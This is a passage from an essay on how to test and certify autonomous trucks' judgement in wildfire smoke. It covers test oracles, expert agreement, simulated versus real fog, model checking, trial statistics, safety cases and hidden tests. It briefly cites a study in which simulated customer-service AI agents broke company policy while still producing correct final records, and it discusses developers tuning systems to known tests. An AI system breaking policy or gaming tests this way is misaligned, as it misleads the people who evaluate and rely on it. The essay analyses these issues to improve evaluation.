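Equivalence, the careful and competent driver, and the negligence standard all depend on some knowledge of what people do in such emergencies, which researchers have seldom measured. After the crashes on Interstate 75, investigators could count the vehicles that collided, but to calculate a failure rate they would also have needed to know how many got through safely, how fast those vehicles were going and how far their drivers could see. Drivers who slow down in smoke and get through safely do not usually appear in any record.

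General crash statistics cannot fill the gap. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania figures in which the death rate per mile varies about fivefold by road type alone. Smoke, darkness and a heavy load could each change it further. To address this, the British draft requires that the human drivers used for comparison be sober, attentive and law-abiding, and that they drive in similar places and circumstances. Somebody would first have to collect that data for driving in smoke.

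Researchers should be able to collect some of the data on how people drive in smoke. The 0.4 seconds in the UN model came from experiments in a Japanese driving simulator, and similar experiments could be run with smoke. Volunteers would drive towards plumes of different thickness while the simulator recorded when they slowed, where they stopped and what made them set off again. Roadside cameras at places prone to fog could show whether people drive the same way when the danger is real.

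The results might show that the typical driver goes too fast to stop within the distance they can see. Suppose half of the volunteers drive at 80 km/h or more when they can see only 50 metres, while driving examiners who watch the recordings would pass nobody above 60 km/h (invented figures). A truck that only had to match the typical driver could drive at 80 km/h. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, it would need about 72 metres to stop.

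## How can judgement be tested before a system enters service?

A pass mark is useful only if a tester can apply it to a particular run. Suppose a driverless truck meets thin smoke at dusk, slows to 50 km/h and drives through. Three experienced drivers watch the recording. One would have done the same, another would have left at the exit just before the smoke, and the third would have stopped on the shoulder. The tester has a complete record of what the truck did but can't mark it, because the drivers disagree.

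### The test-oracle problem

Software engineers call whatever decides whether a test result is right a "test oracle". Arithmetic is the oracle for a calculator, but there is no comparable reference for how an autonomous truck should behave in smoke. The difficulty of finding one is called the test-oracle problem. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of how to score software agents, points out that an oracle always returns a verdict, but the verdict may not be valid.

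Researchers sometimes simply stipulate which action counts as correct. *MoDitector* (2025) presents a tool that traces a failed driving test to the part of the software at fault. Its evaluation required a correct plan for each scene, and because so many plans were possible, it used immediate braking as the safest. That standard is reasonable when a pedestrian steps out, but it would also pass a truck that stops abruptly in its lane in smoke with traffic behind it.

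A panel of experts is a better source of answers, provided they judge each scene separately before they discuss it. The developer can then measure how far they agree. Simple percentages mislead here. If two experts each answer "slow down" in 90 per cent of scenes, they will agree in 82 per cent of them by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

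If the two experts agree in 85 per cent of scenes, kappa is only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

*AutoMT* (2025) describes software that turns traffic rules into driving tests. Experts approved 93 per cent of the tests from German rules and 94 per cent of those from Californian rules, but agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.42 for the German set and 0.94 for the Californian one. The researchers suspected that unfamiliar road signs and ambiguous translation had lowered the German figure. A developer who gets a low kappa should check for causes like these before blaming the truck or the experts.

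Some projects do not collect separate judgements. *TriDrive* (2026), a paper on a driver-monitoring system, planned to use two independent raters but replaced them with a five-member discussion committee, so it could not estimate agreement. A committee judging the smoke at dusk would produce a single answer, which would hide the fact that its members had started with three different ones.

When experts still disagree after discussion, more than one action may be right. The tester can then accept any action in an agreed set, as the harbour experiment did with its numbered paths. But the set can easily become too broad. In that experiment, holding position would have passed in nearly half of the scenes.

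People often find it easier to agree on what the truck must not do. The three drivers would probably all forbid it to enter the smoke at 100 km/h, stop in the lane when the shoulder is empty, or set off while a firefighter is holding up a hand. But a truck that never leaves the depot would satisfy all three prohibitions, so the tester must also require it to complete ordinary trips.

A tester can also compare two runs without knowing the correct behaviour in either, as AutoMT's tests do. For example, the truck should not go faster when the smoke is thicker. This comparison catches inconsistent behaviour, but it would pass a truck that drives at 100 km/h in all conditions.

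Whichever oracle the tester uses, it should cover how the truck behaved as well as how the run ended. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study of simulated airline customer service in which 8 to 17 per cent of the agents' changes to records broke company policy even though the final record was correct. A truck that races through smoke and happens to meet nobody is similar. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a framework that the engineering company and its partners wrote for the UK's Department for Transport, recommends recording such a run as a near miss. If a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who never steps into its path, the tester should still log a failure. Logging these failures also makes testing more efficient, because testers can find a fault without a collision.

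### Situational judgement tests for people

Medical schools have a similar problem with applicants. In a situational judgement test, candidates read a short description of a difficult situation and rate or rank possible responses, and examiners compare their answers with those of experts. *Evaluation of Situational Judgment Tests in student selection in Indonesia* (Soemantri, Findyartini and colleagues, 2022) describes how one school built its test. Staff wrote 112 scenarios, each with five to eight responses. A panel of 102 experts and 20 students rated the responses on a four-point scale from very appropriate to very inappropriate. The researchers kept a response only if at least 70 per cent of the panel put it on the same side of the scale. They kept 412 responses and dropped 176, or 30 per cent.

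The threshold makes the test fair to mark, but it removes the questions on which sensible people disagree. A medical school can drop those questions because it only has to compare candidates. The truck will encounter disputed scenes in service, so its developer has to keep them in the test and mark the truck on whether it takes any of the forbidden actions.

Even a rule that forbids an action needs to specify when it applies. *Integrity situational judgement test for medical school selection* distinguishes judging what to do from judging what not to do, but cautions that sorting responses into good and bad types may be too simple, since an honest response might mean betraying a friend. Similarly, stopping in a traffic lane is usually wrong but is right when somebody is lying in the road ahead.

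Scores on these tests predict later behaviour only weakly. MacIntosh, Henning and colleagues (2026), in *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, pooled 27 studies of tests in which candidates give their own answers in writing or on video. The correlation with measures of professional and interpersonal performance was 0.22. An earlier review, mostly of tests with fixed answers, had found 0.32. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for, which is about 5 and 10 per cent. (The lead author of the 2026 review works in industry, though most of the others don't use such tests.)

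The timing and content of the test seem to matter. *Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training* (Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues, 2025) followed 705 students at one British medical school. A score one standard deviation higher on a second-year test of professional conduct was associated with 36 per cent lower odds of a later recorded lapse. The more general test taken at application showed no significant relationship with lapses. In *A Cross-sectional Study of Current Doctors' Performance*, doctors averaged 65.2 per cent on the judgement section of a modified admissions test and lay people 63.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. A general hazard quiz may be just as poor at identifying a good driver, and scenes from the truck's own routes should be more informative.

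Examiners can also assume that a medical student who answers well can see the patient, but a truck's software might choose the right answer to every written question about smoke and still fail to detect smoke on the road.

### Varying the scene

In a scenario test, the developer puts the vehicle into a fixed event, such as smoke across the road with a stopped car inside, and varies the details. Five values each for visibility, speed, load, grip, daylight and the gap to the vehicle behind give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At ten minutes a run, testing them all on a track would take 108 days of continuous running. A well-chosen set of 25 runs can include every pair of values, but it covers only a fifth of the combinations of three, so it might omit a full load on a wet road at night.

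Scenario tests work well for finding where behaviour changes, such as the visibility at which the truck first drives too fast. They can't show how the system would handle an event that nobody put in the scenario.

### Does simulated fog match real fog?

Engineers can run all 15,625 combinations in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which the results can mislead. A simulator that is easier than real driving gives false confidence, because failures that would happen on the road don't occur in it. One that differs from reality in other ways gives false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults the real vehicle doesn't have. The review searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy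 together with driving behaviour, and even those do not establish which simulator errors change a test verdict.

In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated fog. They drove a car with a camera, lidar and radar around Beijing in winter and labelled 1,604 frames recorded in fog. They then took software trained only in clear weather and scored it out of 100 on how well it found cars.

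| Sensor | Real fog | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Lidar | 37.6 | 24.4 |

The simulated images made the camera look three to four times better than it was, while the simulated lidar data made the lidar look worse, so a developer would have trusted the camera too much and the lidar too little. The camera range excludes a fourth simulation method, which probably didn't alter the images at all, because it gave 38.8 in fog and exactly the same score in five other conditions. Wang and colleagues added the simulated fog to different scenes, recorded in clear weather, so some of the difference may come from the scenes.

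Simulated fog that looks right to people is not necessarily right for a machine. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) added fog to clear-weather images by calculating how it scatters light, and used a training set of 270,000 images. In 440 comparisons, people preferred these images to those of an established method 93 per cent of the time. But when they trained detectors on the simulated fog first and real fog afterwards, the best result was only 1.2 points out of 100 better than with real fog alone. With the usual training settings, the simulated fog made the detectors worse. The study was about training, but a developer who chooses a simulator for testing because its images look convincing runs the same risk.

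Smoke adds a further difficulty because a plume is local. According to *Fog-FWL* (2026), common lidar fog models assume the same fog along every laser ray, so they can't represent a patch in front of one object. The paper introduces a simulator with uneven fog, which is closer to what a smoke test needs. Simulators are also hard to check against real conditions. Panwar and colleagues compared fog datasets and found that those of real fog lack calibrated densities, while those with graded densities are simulated, so a developer can't use them to find out whether a simulated visibility of 50 metres matches a real one.

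Running each test in several simulators helps a little. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same driving software sometimes cut across a sequence of sharp turns in two simulators but stayed in its lane in others. The researchers could predict such disagreements fairly well, which can help a developer choose which results to repeat on a track. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence, because they may share the same error, such as a wrong model of smoke.

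### Fog chambers and test tracks

Engineers can fill a chamber with fog of known density and measure how far away each sensor can detect a target. They can use these measurements to correct a simulator. Mohamed and Huang mention one lidar model designed to reproduce results from a chamber 30 metres long. A truck at highway speed needs much more than 30 metres to stop, so a chamber of that size can be used to test the truck's sensors but not its driving.

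A test track provides real brakes, real tyres and enough room. The stopped car can be a soft dummy, or exist only in software while a real truck brakes for it on an empty track. Wind makes smoke hard to repeat, so testers have to measure its density on every run. Smoke machines usually produce liquid droplets, whereas a burning tyre gives off soot, and lidar may respond to the two differently. A pass in machine smoke is therefore only moderate evidence that the truck would respond correctly to smoke from a tyre fire.

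HORIBA MIRA argues in its framework that much of the testing should take place on the route where the vehicle will work. A developer that has tested only in Greenwich and Coventry, for example, should not get approval for Milton Keynes. Fire crews can't burn the verge of a public road to test how a truck handles smoke, but the developer can use the road to test everything else the truck would need to do in smoke, such as finding the nearest shoulder.

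### Checking every state of the decision software

Model checking works on a simplified model of the software that chooses the action. Engineers list the conditions the software responds to, such as "smoke detected" or "officer signalling halt", and how each can change. They write the requirement in temporal logic, and the checker explores every state the model can reach. If a sequence of events breaks the requirement, the checker prints that sequence.

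A completed check covers every possible sequence, including combinations too rare to stage, whereas a thousand road tests cover only a thousand. However, engineers have to leave things out because the number of states grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions give up to 1,024 combinations, and 40 give up to about a trillion. A checker would have found the fault that made a Waymo car move off when traffic hid the police officer, but only if somebody had included the possibility that the officer could be hidden while the order still applied.

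Like the proofs about the train's rules, the result does not cover perception. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes projects that combine methods for this reason. In one, a robot handing a table leg to a person must establish that the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right before letting go. The researchers used formal verification, which can check that the robot never lets go unless all three conditions hold, and simulation-based testing, which can show how the robot behaves as a simulated person moves.

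### Monitors and the first trips

A runtime monitor can act as the oracle for any requirement that engineers have written formally. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris that had 20 requirements, including avoiding collisions and limiting the force of the grip. They deliberately introduced faults, and the monitors detected them. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. For a truck, a tester could cover the lidar or delay its data and check whether the monitor reports that the speed is too high. During these tests, the monitor needs a separate measurement of visibility, such as one from a meter beside the track, or it will make the same errors as the truck.

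Staged deployment comes last. The truck first drives with a trained person at the wheel, then without one on a few routes in good conditions, and the developer widens the limits as evidence accumulates. This is the only method here that exposes the truck to real emergencies, but it is slow. The person at the wheel will also rightly take over when smoke appears, which ends the test just when the truck's judgement matters most. The developer can replay the recording to see what the truck would have done next, but only in simulation.

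Railways have traditionally relied on long experience. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people from the British rail industry and found that many judged a line safe in retrospect, after years with few casualties. Those who had worked on a new line followed guidelines from earlier routes. There are no earlier routes to provide such guidelines for the first driverless trucks that encounter wildfire smoke.

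### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a truck mishandles a share p of the smoke it meets. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent, the developer needs enough clean trials that a truck with a 1 per cent failure rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of the same record:

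0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials, if none of them fails. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials for the 1 per cent limit. If the developer repairs the software after a failure, the count should start again, because the earlier runs tested a different version.

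The result depends on three assumptions, the first of which is that the trials are independent. Suppose the 299 trials consist of about 30 runs at each of ten sites, and whether the truck copes depends almost entirely on the site. The developer then has little more than ten independent trials, and ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent.

The second assumption is that the trials resemble the emergencies the truck will meet, in the same proportions. Suppose 30 of the 299 trials take place at night, but half of all real smoke encounters do. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a night-time failure rate of up to 9.5 per cent, so the overall rate in service could be almost 5 per cent even if the truck never failed by day. A developer can correct for time of day, because accident records include it, but can't correct for every feature that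 matters without a list of future fires to sample from. Past fires are a partial substitute, but the records omit unreported smoke, and next summer's fires may be different.

The third assumption is that the oracle is reliable. If it misses half of the real failures, 299 clean trials show a failure rate below 2 per cent instead of 1. An oracle can miss that many even when its verdicts match those of experts in nearly all cases. For *PlanContext* (2026), a test of driving decisions, three reviewers checked 11,500 automated verdicts, and their consensus differed from the software in about 0.7 per cent of cases. That is a good result for comparing models, but if a truck fails in 10 runs out of 1,000, an oracle with the same error rate could miss seven of the ten failures.

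### A short safety argument about smoke

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for autonomous systems with machine learning, divide it into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. They also record "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. Developers must make a vague top-level claim precise before evidence can support it. For the claim "the vehicle does not enter dangerous smoke", they might define dangerous smoke as smoke that leaves the truck less than 25 metres of clear road (an invented figure).

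| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The definition covers all smoke that is too dangerous to enter | Stopping calculation; accident reports; interviews with drivers | Thinner smoke may be toxic |
| **Weakest link:** the truck detects such smoke at least 200 metres before reaching it | 299 staged plumes without a miss; simulation corrected with track data | Staged plumes may not resemble real ones |
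| After detecting it, the software always commands a stop or an exit before the smoke | Model checking | The model may omit a condition, such as a closed exit |
| The truck carries out the command in time | 2,995 clean braking trials, fully loaded and on wet roads | The brakes may be hot from a long descent |

Bloomfield and colleagues also require a side claim, which justifies the step from the separate claims to the top claim. Here the side claim fails at first, because a gust can blow smoke across the road 50 metres ahead of the truck, which then cannot detect it at 200 metres. The developer has to add a claim about smoke that appears suddenly, or restrict the top claim to smoke that was already there.

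If the definition and the model are right, the trials show that the truck misses dangerous smoke in at most 1 per cent of encounters and brakes too late in at most 0.1 per cent. It therefore enters the smoke in at most 1.1 per cent of encounters, even if the two failures never occur together. Each limit has 95 per cent confidence, so the developer can have at least 90 per cent confidence in both together. The evidence does not support the claim that the truck "does not enter" dangerous smoke, because a fleet that met 1,000 such plumes a year could enter 11 of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on the pass mark. Making the braking ten times more reliable would only reduce the total from 1.1 to 1.01 per cent.

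Detection is the weakest part of the argument because all 299 results could be genuine and still not support the claim. If the testers used one smoke machine on calm days, they have shown only that the truck detects that machine's smoke on calm days. More runs with the same machine would not help. The developer could instead have people drive the trucks past planned burns in different regions, and compare the sensor recordings with those from the track. Until the two match, it would be sensible to keep driverless trucks away from areas with fire warnings. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) states that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so evidence from grass fires on open highways would not carry over to a tunnel.

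### Tests the developer has not seen

A developer who knows the scenarios can adjust the software until it passes them. The trial calculation then no longer applies, because passing the 299 scenes is little evidence that the truck would pass a 300th. Even an honest engineer who fixes each failure as it appears will end up with a clean record on those scenes, whether or not the truck has improved elsewhere.

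The usual answer is for an independent body to hold the tests and keep them hidden. Examiners of people do much the same. Soemantri and colleagues, for example, ran their test under exam conditions to keep it secure and chose a type of question on which coaching helps less. Hidden tests make it pointless to memorise particular scenes and restore some of the value of the calculation.

Hidden tests lose their value if the developer can keep retaking them. Suppose a truck mishandles 5 per cent of smoke scenes and the hidden test draws 20 scenes at random. The truck has a 36 per cent chance of handling all 20 correctly and passing (0.95²⁰). If it can take five tests and needs to pass only one, the chance rises to 89 per cent without any change to the software. The testing body therefore has to limit the number of attempts or count the failures from all of them.

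Keeping test scenes secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The reviewers of *PlanContext* found that 3 of 500 scenes were in the wrong category, and that some navigation labels didn't make clear whether the car should turn or change lane. The testing body could publish the requirements, the forbidden actions and the range of conditions, and hide only the particular combinations it will draw. After each round, it could replace the scenes it had used with new ones and release the old ones so that developers could challenge the marking.

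The testing body's hidden scenes would answer most of the objection about tuning, but not the doubt about staged plumes. If they come from the same simulator or smoke machine as the developer's own scenes, a truck tuned to that kind of smoke will pass them too. The body would need its own recordings of real fires, from places and seasons the developer did not choose.
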